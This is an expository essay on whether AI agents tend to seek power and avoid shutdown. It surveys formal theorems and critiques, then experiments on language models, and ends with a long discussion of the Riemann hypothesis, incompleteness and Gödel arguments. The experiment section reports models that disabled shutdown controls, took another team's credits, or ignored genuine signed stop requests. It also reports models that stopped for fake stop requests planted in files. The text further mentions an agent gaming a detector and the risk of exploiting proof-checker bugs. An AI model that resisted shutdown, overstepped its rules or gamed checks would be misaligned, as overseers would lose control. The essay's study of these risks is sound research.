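In the example, D′ is staying shut down and D is staying in A, B or C. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's makes A the best state to stay in. Each reward assignment that makes shutdown best therefore has its own partner that makes the larger branch best. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown in many environments where they could stay in other states instead.

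The theorem is not a tautology, because the optimal move can lead to a state with less power. In one of the paper's environments, one first move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another leads to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3, because going through the more powerful state is a detour for most reward functions.

### Rules that fall short of optimal

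The swapping argument relies only on the fact that optimal agents change their choice when we swap the rewards. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) turn this fact into a general condition. Let p(X | θ) be the probability that a decision rule picks an outcome in the set X when its setting is θ, which might be a utility function. The rule is n-fold retargetable from A to B if every setting that makes A more likely than B has n rearrangements that make B more likely than A, and no two settings share a rearrangement. They prove that, for such a rule, the rearrangements of any setting that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1, so B is at least as likely as A in at least n/(n + 1) of all that setting's rearrangements.

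Many rules that are far from optimal meet the condition when B contains n copies of A. One such rule picks at random among all outcomes above some threshold, and another draws a few outcomes at random and takes the best. Even a rule that always picks the worst outcome meets the condition. The result covers any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the options. An agent that can compare only two outcomes therefore has the same statistical tendency as one that compares them all.

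The agent must still be able to reach the outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player explores a temple and collects keys and swords. Suppose we reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, explores so poorly that no reward of this kind gets it out of the first room. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms will leave the first if a sword is worth more than a key, so swapping those two rewards changes where it goes.

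They speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be easier to retarget. If so, greater competence strengthens the tendency to seek power, and an agent too weak to find a way to gain power will not show it. The argument also assumes something close to orthogonality, namely that the same procedure can serve many different goals.

### An example with four ends

We can calculate how much each kind of weakness matters in the example with shutdown and the three other ends. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same continuous distribution, each end is equally likely to be the best. An optimal agent that cares only about which end it reaches therefore takes the larger branch, which leads to three of the four ends, with probability 3/4.

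The same is true of any rule that treats the four ends alike, meaning that relabelling the ends relabels its choice in the same way and changes nothing else. Such a rule must pick each end with probability 1/4, however little it computes.

| Decision rule | Probability of the larger branch |
|---|---|
| Pick the best of the four ends | 3/4 |
| Draw two ends at random and pick the better | 3/4 |
| Pick an end at random | 3/4 |
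| Toss a coin at the first fork | 1/2 |
| Accept shutdown unless it can prove another end better; finds half the proofs | 3/8 |
| Accept A unless it can prove another end better; finds half the proofs | 7/8 |

The coin toss makes the two first moves equally likely, but not the four ends, so the theorem does not apply to it in the same way. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

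The agent that picks an outcome at random usually avoids shutdown, but its average reward is the same whether or not it is shut down. The agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, so avoiding shutdown is not an instrumental subgoal for it. We therefore can't tell from a count of outcomes whether an agent seeks power as a means to something else.

The last two agents in the table leave their default only if they find a proof that another end is better. When shutdown is the default, another end is better with probability 3/4, and the agent finds a proof of this half the time, so it takes the larger branch with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. When A is the default, the agent accepts shutdown only if shutdown is best (probability 1/4) and it finds the proof (probability 1/2). It therefore accepts shutdown with probability 1/8 and takes the larger branch with probability 7/8.

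Both agents are equally bad at finding proofs, so the difference comes entirely from the default. If their designers chose the default at random from the four ends, the average would be 1/4 × 3/8 + 3/4 × 7/8 = 3/4, the same as for an optimal agent. The limit on what the agent can prove matters because it leaves the agent with its default more often. The calculation is the same whether a proof is missing because the agent ran out of time or because the statement is independent of its formal system.

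The theorem counts assignments of rewards and doesn't give the overall probability that the agent takes the larger branch. Suppose the agent that shuts down by default finds 60% of the proofs. For three quarters of the assignments, it is then more likely to take the larger branch than to shut down, so the rule is threefold retargetable. But its overall probability of taking the larger branch is 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45.

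Limited knowledge can also change which branch gives an agent more power. In another example from Turner and colleagues, a left branch leads to two outcomes and a right branch to three. On the right, two of the outcomes can each be reached by only one action out of 10^(10^10), and every other action leads to the third. An optimal agent has more power on the right. An agent that learns by trial and error will probably never find the two rare actions, so it has more power on the left, where it can reach both outcomes.

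With rewards between 0 and 100, an agent that acts at random in this environment averages 50. It averages 75 if it learns to reach the three easy ends, and about 83 if it learns to reach all five. An agent with limited knowledge therefore gains power by learning how its environment works, as Omohundro and Bostrom would expect.

### Ranking options by power

The theorems above apply to one kind of process and to goals that consist of rewards for states. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for more general results. In the paper's model, an agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of at least three outcomes. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

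Tarsney's "random agent" maximises the expected value of a utility function we don't know. We express our ignorance in three assumptions: a set of utilities is equally probable however it is assigned to outcomes, no range of utility functions has zero probability, and the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. The table gives the results for a choice between two options, X and Y.

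| How X gives more power than Y | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | It is more likely to choose X than Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range | It almost certainly chooses X |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more, after we relabel the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose X as Y |
| Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's range after we relabel the outcomes | It is more likely to choose X than Y |

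"Strictly inside" means that X lets the agent take any lottery Y offers and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that prefers some outcome to another can therefore do better with X than with Y.

Survival roughly fits the first row. An agent that survives can do nothing, which is a destroyed agent's only option, or it can do something else. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that if we define power as the ability to get what one wants, proving that power is useful is easy and uninteresting. Tarsney replies that the results also show when an agent would give something up for power. For example, if Y's lotteries lie strictly inside X's range, an agent that wants anything will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for a chance of getting X instead of Y.

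But real options can rarely be ranked so easily, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options can be convergent even in the weakest sense. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two options. The first lets it rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

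Suppose three outcomes are worth 1 to the agent and one is worth 0. With the first option, the agent can rule out the bad outcome and get 1, while the second option gives it 5/6. If instead one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0, the first option gives it 1/3 and the second gives it 1/2. Which option a random agent is likely to choose depends on which kind of utility function is more common, and we don't know enough about its goals to tell.

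Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which would let them bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. It is less predictive for agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want.

All of these results assume that the agent picks the best lottery it can reach. Having more options can never make such an agent worse off, but an agent that cannot tell its options apart has no reason to give anything up to get more of them.

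### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks such theorems tell us little about the risk from AI. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- They are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

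Thorstad writes that money is useful for many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent might value power but be unwilling to harm anyone to get it. Thorstad adds that power in Turner and colleagues' sense is equally useful to an agent whose goal is to save whales.

This objection does not refute the theorems, but it limits what follows from them. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, and write that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

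Thorstad also questions the counting. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep, and which it can move around in but never leave. The theorem now favours Dreamland because it contains more options. In the four-end example, replacing shutdown with nine such ends would give the agent a 9/12 probability of ending up in Dreamland and only a 3/12 probability of going to A, B or C.

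This would be an easy way to make real agents safe if the theorem were a good guide to their behavior. More plausibly, real agents would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, and counting states is a poor guide to what they would do. This is because the figure of 9/12 assumes nine independent rewards. If the nine ends always have the same reward, the probability that they are best falls back to 1/4. The prediction therefore depends on how we divide the world into states and on whether the agent values them independently.

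Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values does not tell us which values it is likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives another possible set of values, but he could not easily have ended up with it. Training similarly makes some goals far more likely than others. The 3/4 in the example is therefore a reasonable estimate only if we have no information that distinguishes the four ends, and we usually have some for a trained agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good reward functions, but think it may be hard to find ones that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

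Gallow raises a different doubt, which Thorstad reports. Even if agents tend to keep their options open, disempowering humans may remove some of those options, because it leaves fewer other agents to interact with. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the usefulness of self-preservation does not by itself show that shutting AI down will be catastrophically difficult. The argument for that conclusion needs strong extra premises, and the experimental case needs much more evidence.

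### Experiments with language models

Early experiments on shutdown gave ambiguous results. In one well-known set of tests, language models often sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish simple maths problems, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda later traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed the tests in *Instrumental Choices* to distinguish between such explanations.

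The study gave ten models seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget or finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling the shutdown controls. Each task was run three times per model under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the rates for six of the conditions, with 210 runs in each.

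| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the instructions stress that success is critical | 1.9% |
| The rules about the shortcut are vague | 6.7% |
| The rules permit the shortcut | 8.1% |
| The rules permit the shortcut, but it is useless | 0.5% |
| The rules forbid the shortcut, and the official procedure does not work | 17.6% |

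The comparison between the useful and useless shortcuts is the most informative, because the models were permitted to take both. They took the shortcut much more often when it helped, as we would expect if they took it as a means to an end. Telling them that success was critical made no difference.

Behaviour also varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When the official procedure failed in the budget task, GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both models faced the same incentive, so the incentive alone did not determine their behaviour.

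Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. They also caution that the results do not confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is about agents with widely different final goals, but the experiments varied the circumstances of a task much more than the agent's final goal.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested shutdown on a larger scale. They inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work, then gave each recording to a model to see how it would continue. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its trusted operator. The 63,000 tests covered every combination of seven models, 150 tasks (50 from each of three collections), six wordings of the request and ten places to insert it.

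The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 1.4% on recorded conversations with software developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. Some models checked the signature, learned that the request was genuine, and still carried on.

Their stated reasons only partly match the instrumental argument. In 25.8% of the noncompliant responses in the developer conversations, they put the task ahead of the request, much as Omohundro's chess robot would. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 38.6%, was that the request looked suspicious. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. The stated reasons may also differ from what caused the behaviour.

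As in the four-end example, the default may explain some of this, because an agent in the middle of a task normally continues unless something makes it stop. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, failures to comply on Terminal-Bench rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen and from 0% to 23.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5. In 77% of the failures across all the models and both benchmarks used for this test, the model carried on without refusing or asking for a delay. A model could do this without working out that shutdown would prevent it from finishing.

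A model that always stops may not be safer. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake requests to stop in the files and data the models read during their tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rarely resisted genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

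## A machine told to settle the Riemann hypothesis

An agent that resists shutdown usually expects to finish its task, but a mathematical task may have no end, and the agent may be unable to find this out. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis might take over the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeat the suggestion in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the machine turns the whole Solar System, including the people who wanted the answer, into computers.

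Bostrom had earlier imagined an AI whose only goal is to calculate decimal places of pi indefinitely. Settling the Riemann hypothesis looks like a safer goal, because one answer would complete it.

The Riemann hypothesis is about how closely a simple estimate matches the number of primes up to n. The estimate is the number we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. In the simplest version of the hypothesis, which Aaronson (2026) gives in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the error is never much larger than √n. For n = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 78,627 and the true number is 78,498, so the error is 129, well below √n = 1,000.

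Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in terms of the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, which he extended to complex numbers s. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the "critical line", where the real part of s is 1/2.

### Three situations

Jeffrey Lagarias proved in 2002 that the hypothesis is equivalent to an elementary inequality. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and Hₙ for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every n above 1,

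σ(n) < Hₙ + exp(Hₙ) · ln(Hₙ).

For n = 12, the left side is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 + 12 = 28 and the right side is about 28.32. If the hypothesis were false, a program that tested each n in turn would eventually find one that broke the inequality.

Suppose the machine's goal is to find a proof or a refutation in a fixed formal system F, which contains ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements. It searches through all possible proofs in order of length. There are three possibilities:

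- F proves the hypothesis, and the search ends with a proof.
- F refutes the hypothesis, and the search ends with a refutation. This happens whenever the hypothesis is false, because a finite calculation for the failing n amounts to a refutation.
- The hypothesis is independent of F, and the search never ends. The hypothesis must then be true, since F would otherwise refute it.

The machine can't have a general test for whether a statement is independent of F, because such a test would let us solve the halting problem. Given a program p, we would test whether F settles the statement "p never stops". If it does, we can search until we find the proof or refutation. If it doesn't, p runs forever, because a record of p stopping would refute the statement.

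The question is limit computable, but a machine whose guess is still "independent" after a billion years could find a proof at its next step.

The machine might not need a general test, since it has only one statement to settle. But F cannot prove that the Riemann hypothesis is independent of F. The argument that the hypothesis must be true if it is independent is simple enough to carry out in F. So if F proved the hypothesis independent, it would also prove the hypothesis, which would then not be independent. A stronger system might prove the independence, but it would then also prove the hypothesis.

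The continuum hypothesis, which is about the sizes of infinite sets, differs from the Riemann hypothesis in that no calculation could refute it. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that set theory (ZFC) cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it. Both results assume that ZFC is consistent. A machine told to settle the continuum hypothesis in ZFC could find these results and stop searching, so unprovability prolongs a search only when the machine hasn't found such a result.

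In that case the machine always has a reason to acquire more computers, because a proof might be just beyond what it has searched. How much they help depends on its method. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since it began. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, a blind search that used that many operations would barely get beyond proofs of 70 characters, and each further character would take 50 times as much computing. A machine that understood this would look for a better method before turning the Solar System into computers.

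### What stops the search

An agent can stop without knowing which situation it is in, if searching costs something. Suppose settling the question is worth 100 and each unit of search costs 1. The agent thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that an answer exists within its reach. If one does, each unit of search has a 1/10 chance of finding it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is within reach after n failures is

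pₙ = 0.9ⁿ / (1 + 0.9ⁿ).

The next unit of search is worth 100 × 1/10 × pₙ = 10pₙ on average. After 20 failures, pₙ is 0.108, so the next unit is worth 1.08 and the agent continues. After 21 failures, pₙ is 0.099, so the next unit is worth 0.99, which is below the break-even value of 1. More failures would lower pₙ further, so the agent stops. It still assigns a probability of about 10% to an answer being within reach. If none is, the agent can stop without determining whether the statement is independent or its shortest proof is just too long.

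If search is free, the agent never stops, because 10pₙ is always above zero.

Between these two cases, the agent's behaviour depends on how hard it believes the problem is. In the calculation above, a long run of failures is strong evidence that there is nothing to find. An agent might instead believe that a proof could be any length, and that each doubling of its total effort has a 1/10 chance of success, however much it has already done. Failure is then much weaker evidence. The table shows when each agent stops.

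| Cost of a unit of search | Chance of 1/10 per unit, if an answer is within reach | Chance of 1/10 per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | After 21 units | After 15 units |
| 0.25 | After 35 units | After 61 units |
| 0.01 | After 66 units | After 1,520 units |
| 0 | Never | Never |

When the same search takes a hundredth of the resources, the first agent searches about three times as much and the second about 100 times as much. The second agent is more worrying, and its belief is reasonable for a famous unsolved problem.

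Bostrom's machine is close to the bottom row. Its only goal is the answer, so it has no other use for matter and energy, and using them up does not lower its utility. It may still hold back if taking resources would lead people to switch it off, but only while they are able to. A designer could add a penalty for computing to the utility function, which would work if the agent couldn't get computers that the penalty didn't cover.

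Finding a proof might not end the search either, because the machine may doubt that the proof is correct, much as Bostrom's paperclip maker keeps counting its 32 paperclips. If there is one chance in a million that the proof is wrong, another check is worth at most 100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001. The machine would stop checking if each check carried a penalty larger than that, but with no penalty it would go on forever.

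### The proof of November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked a research version of Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it found a new result on a related problem, offered to write it up as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* describes the result as AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes, but says the hypothesis was no closer to a solution.

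According to Aaronson, AI had proved by October that the zeros lie at most 3/8 from the critical line. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions that describe how primes divide among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...

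In a short announcement, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of Sergei Stepanov's argument for an easier version of the problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function with a zero repeated many times at each point he wanted to count. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so if each zero repeats many times, there can't be too many different ones. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number.

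The new proof replaces repetition with a chain of "theta lifts". Each lift turns one highly symmetric function into another and takes the place of one repetition. Alpöge had found a simpler setting where such a trick worked, and steered Claude towards the right version for the primes. Claude suggested that for a sum over primes up to X, the chain should have about √X lifts. Alpöge expects this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians. Claude's timeline of the work begins on October 6, about six weeks before the announcement.

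*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into three steps:

1. The chains of theta lifts give an upper bound on certain weighted sums over primes, across arbitrarily late ranges from Y to Y^(3/2).
2. A zero to the right of the critical line would make the sums break this bound somewhere, so there are no such zeros.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

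Nearly all the difficulty is in the first step. Alpöge released no paper, only code for the proof checker Lean. He tried generating a written version, which began by stating that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2 and ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The code is about 17 million lines long, in 175,187 files. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written independently in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. This guarantee assumes that set theory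 is sound, and Gödel's second theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable.

Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a further check found the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. This version passed the same kinds of checks. Rubinstein has also used AI to help write a 265-page guide for human readers, but it still takes thirteen steps of the argument on trust.

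A machine whose only goal was a settled answer would have finished on November 20. Mathematicians also want to understand the proof, and Aaronson expects that to take years.

Making a checker's approval the goal is risky. Aaronson notes that past bugs in Lean allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such weaknesses to "prove" something false. The agent that deleted its own detector's markers to get a perfect score did much the same. The Lean community guarded against such exploits by running several checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not affect the checkers.

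Contrary to Minsky's thought experiment, this project did not seize anyone's resources. That is only weak evidence about the tendency he described, because people at Anthropic decided how much computing to spend and Alpöge guided the search. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a more worried reaction from Yudkowsky, who says that people had named this result more often than any other in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. Yudkowsky argues that the methods should carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including the improvement of AI. If so, the proof matters more for the question of AI self-improvement than for the question of whether machines will seize resources.

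### Thousands of problems at once

The Riemann proof took sustained work on one problem. By contrast, OpenAI's October release contained solutions or progress on 372 problems. An unreleased model had attempted about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* for the contrast between the two approaches.

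One of the 372 is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the approximations that known methods give is intractable in general (unless P = NP). Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof has a Lean certificate, but that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

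The success rate was about 9%. A system with thousands of problems to choose from should therefore switch to a fresh one of about the same value once another prompt has less than a 9% chance of solving the current one. A machine whose goal is to solve a single problem has nothing to switch to, which is why the single goal in Bostrom's version matters so much.

On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two numbers calculated from a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have more terms, but the permanent is still the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. A fast method computes the determinant of an n × n table using a number of additions and multiplications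 that grows only as a fixed power of n.

The permanent has no such method. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives lower bounds on the number of operations it needs of exp(Ω(log^(4/3) n)) from Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log^(5/4) n)) from OpenAI's, where Ω allows for a constant factor. Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than the roughly 2ⁿ operations the best known method takes. Both proofs finish with a diagonal argument, the kind Turing used for the halting problem.

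The permanent is computable, but VP ≠ VNP implies a limit on how far better methods can reduce the work. The corresponding question for proofs is whether P = NP. If it does, a program can find a proof of n characters, whenever one exists, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Gödel raised this possibility in a letter to John von Neumann in 1956. If that power were small, a machine could settle the Riemann hypothesis without much hardware, so it would have little reason to seize more.

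Aaronson thinks this is very unlikely and puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how much time any program needs to solve a standard search problem. He raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

### Incompleteness or cost

Claude could not settle the Riemann hypothesis in August and did so in November. The axioms of mathematics had not changed, so incompleteness cannot explain the failure in August. The obstacle was the amount of computing needed to find the proof with the models and ideas then available. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing he used, so we don't know how much was needed.

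This kind of limit changes quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. In the table of stopping points, a fourfold fall in cost increases one agent's search from 21 units to 35 and the other's from 15 to 61. Cheaper computing doesn't help an agent overcome incompleteness, although the agent may adopt new axioms.

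Busy beavers give a natural order in which a machine could work through simple problems, so we can ask how soon it would meet incompleteness. There are finitely many simple machines with n states, and to identify the busy beaver among them we must know which ones stop. Set theory can settle every case up to five states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* follows the attempts to find the smallest machine whose behaviour set theory cannot settle.

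Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit example in 2016, with about 7,900 states. As *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009) explains in a later update, they thought a machine that listed the theorems of set theory would need too many states, so theirs looked for a counterexample to a statement about graphs instead. The current record holder searches set theory's proofs directly and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent set theory cannot prove that this machine never stops.

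| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| July 2023 | 745 | Johannes Riebel |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| October 11, 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| October 13, 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| October 19, 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| October 21, 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov, with Claude for the formal proof |

A 215-state machine can be fully described in about 525 bytes, so incompleteness affects even very short programs. The smallest machine affected has between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that it has at most 20. After a six-state machine was found to run for an enormously long time before stopping, Aaronson commented under *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower whatever estimate he had before.

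A machine's number of states doesn't indicate how hard it is to determine whether it stops. Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Aaronson designed a 744-state machine that stops exactly if the Riemann hypothesis is false. We now know that this machine runs forever, although it has more than three times as many states as the one whose behavior set theory cannot settle.

Nobody has solved the six-state case either. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* traces the difficulty to machines such as Antihydra, whose behaviour depends on a simple-looking problem about whole numbers. A sequence starts at 8, and each later number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down. A balance starts at 0, rises by 2 for every even number in the sequence, and falls by 1 for every odd one. Antihydra stops if the balance ever reaches −1.

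We don't know whether set theory can prove that this never happens. But if the numbers are even or odd at random, like tosses of a fair coin, the balance rises by 1/2 per step on average. From a balance of 100, the chance of ever reaching −1 is then 0.618^101, or about 10^−21. An agent that had to bet on Antihydra could bet heavily that it never stops, whether the missing proof is very long or doesn't exist.

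Every busy beaver number has a definite value, as Aaronson stresses in a comment on *Busy Beaver Updates*, even when set theory cannot prove what that value is.

So AI was limited by resources on the famous problems it solved in 2026. These problems are a biased sample, because a problem that is independent of the usual axioms can't be solved using those axioms. The roughly 3,600 problems on which OpenAI's model made no reported progress may include some independent ones, but one prompt per problem isn't enough to distinguish them from problems that need more work.

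The Lean proof also leaves open whether the Riemann hypothesis can be proved in a weaker system such as Peano arithmetic, because Lean's logic is stronger than ordinary set theory. Logicians have generally found that modern number theory can be done with much weaker axioms than it appears to use, and this proof may be no exception. But if Peano arithmetic cannot prove the hypothesis, a machine restricted to that system would search forever for a proof, even though mathematicians already have one in Lean. Its designers could end the search by allowing it more axioms, which would require no extra matter.

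### Whether Gödel's theorem favours human mathematicians

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that incompleteness limits machines but not people, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the idea in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). The argument assumes that a machine can prove exactly the statements a human mathematician can. The machine's theorems would then be those of a formal system F, and Gödel's construction gives a statement G that F cannot prove. But the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. The mathematician can therefore prove something the machine can't, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concludes that human understanding depends on physical processes in the brain that no computer can simulate.

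Hilary Putnam pointed out the main flaw in 1960. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician must also know that F is consistent. That seems reasonable for Peano arithmetic. But in the argument F contains everything a human mathematician could ever prove, and its list of axioms might be enormous. Nobody could be sure by inspection that such a system was consistent. Even Gottlob Frege, a great logician, believed his own short list of axioms was consistent until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in 1902.

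In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded, more modestly, that a mathematician might be a machine but unable to find out which one.

For example, a mathematician and a language model would presumably both say that the 215-state machine never stops. Neither can prove this in set theory. Both would rely on the belief that set theory is consistent, and the evidence for that belief is that a century of use has produced no contradiction. If this counts as knowledge for the mathematician, it is hard to see why it shouldn't for the model.

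Lucas also treats the machine as if it could use only one formal system. A program can prove theorems in F, add the axiom that F is consistent, and continue in the stronger system. Turing studied sequences of such systems in 1939. Each new system has its own unprovable statement, as Lucas can reply, but the mathematician also has to keep extending the system, and has no evident way of doing so forever that a program lacks.

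Another reply is that Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and neither people nor language models are consistent. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that the theorems do not limit a machine that is not expected to be infallible. Penrose answers that mathematicians can recognise and correct their mistakes. A program can also do this by sending its work to a proof checker, as Claude did with its work on the Riemann hypothesis.

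In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to avoid Putnam's objection by starting from the claim that mathematicians know their own methods are sound. David Chalmers replied in 1995 that this claim alone leads to a contradiction. A reasoner who could establish the soundness of their own methods could establish anything, by an argument close to Löb's theorem. This holds whether or not the reasoner is a machine, so the contradiction counts against the claim that mathematicians can know their own soundness in this way, not against the claim that they are machines.

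Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, also argues from experience against Penrose, who expected self-reference to be the thing no program could capture. Current systems outperform most people at most intellectual tasks with clear standards of success, and can discuss Gödel's theorem better than most people, although nobody built self-reference into them. A defender of Penrose might credit the Riemann proof to Alpöge's guidance, but could less easily credit human guidance for the October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

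Gödel's theorem doesn't give Minsky's machine a reason to spare mathematicians. The machine would have such a reason if Lucas and Penrose were right, because mathematicians could then see truths that no computer it built could reach.

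## The argument that unknowable truths make every agent seek power

Gödel's theorems also appear in an argument that every intelligent agent will end up seeking power, whatever goal its designers gave it. The argument comes from several posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, by an author who signs as "DL" in *Alignment is not intelligent*. The shortest version, in *Orthogonality Thesis burden of proof*, has four steps:

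1. There is an intelligent agent.
2. The agent comes to understand Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Fitch's paradox of knowability, and black swan theory (the idea that events nobody foresaw can have enormous effects). It concludes that it doesn't know what it doesn't know.
3. It infers that there might be something it cares about but doesn't know about.
4. It searches for this thing forever, which basically means seeking power.

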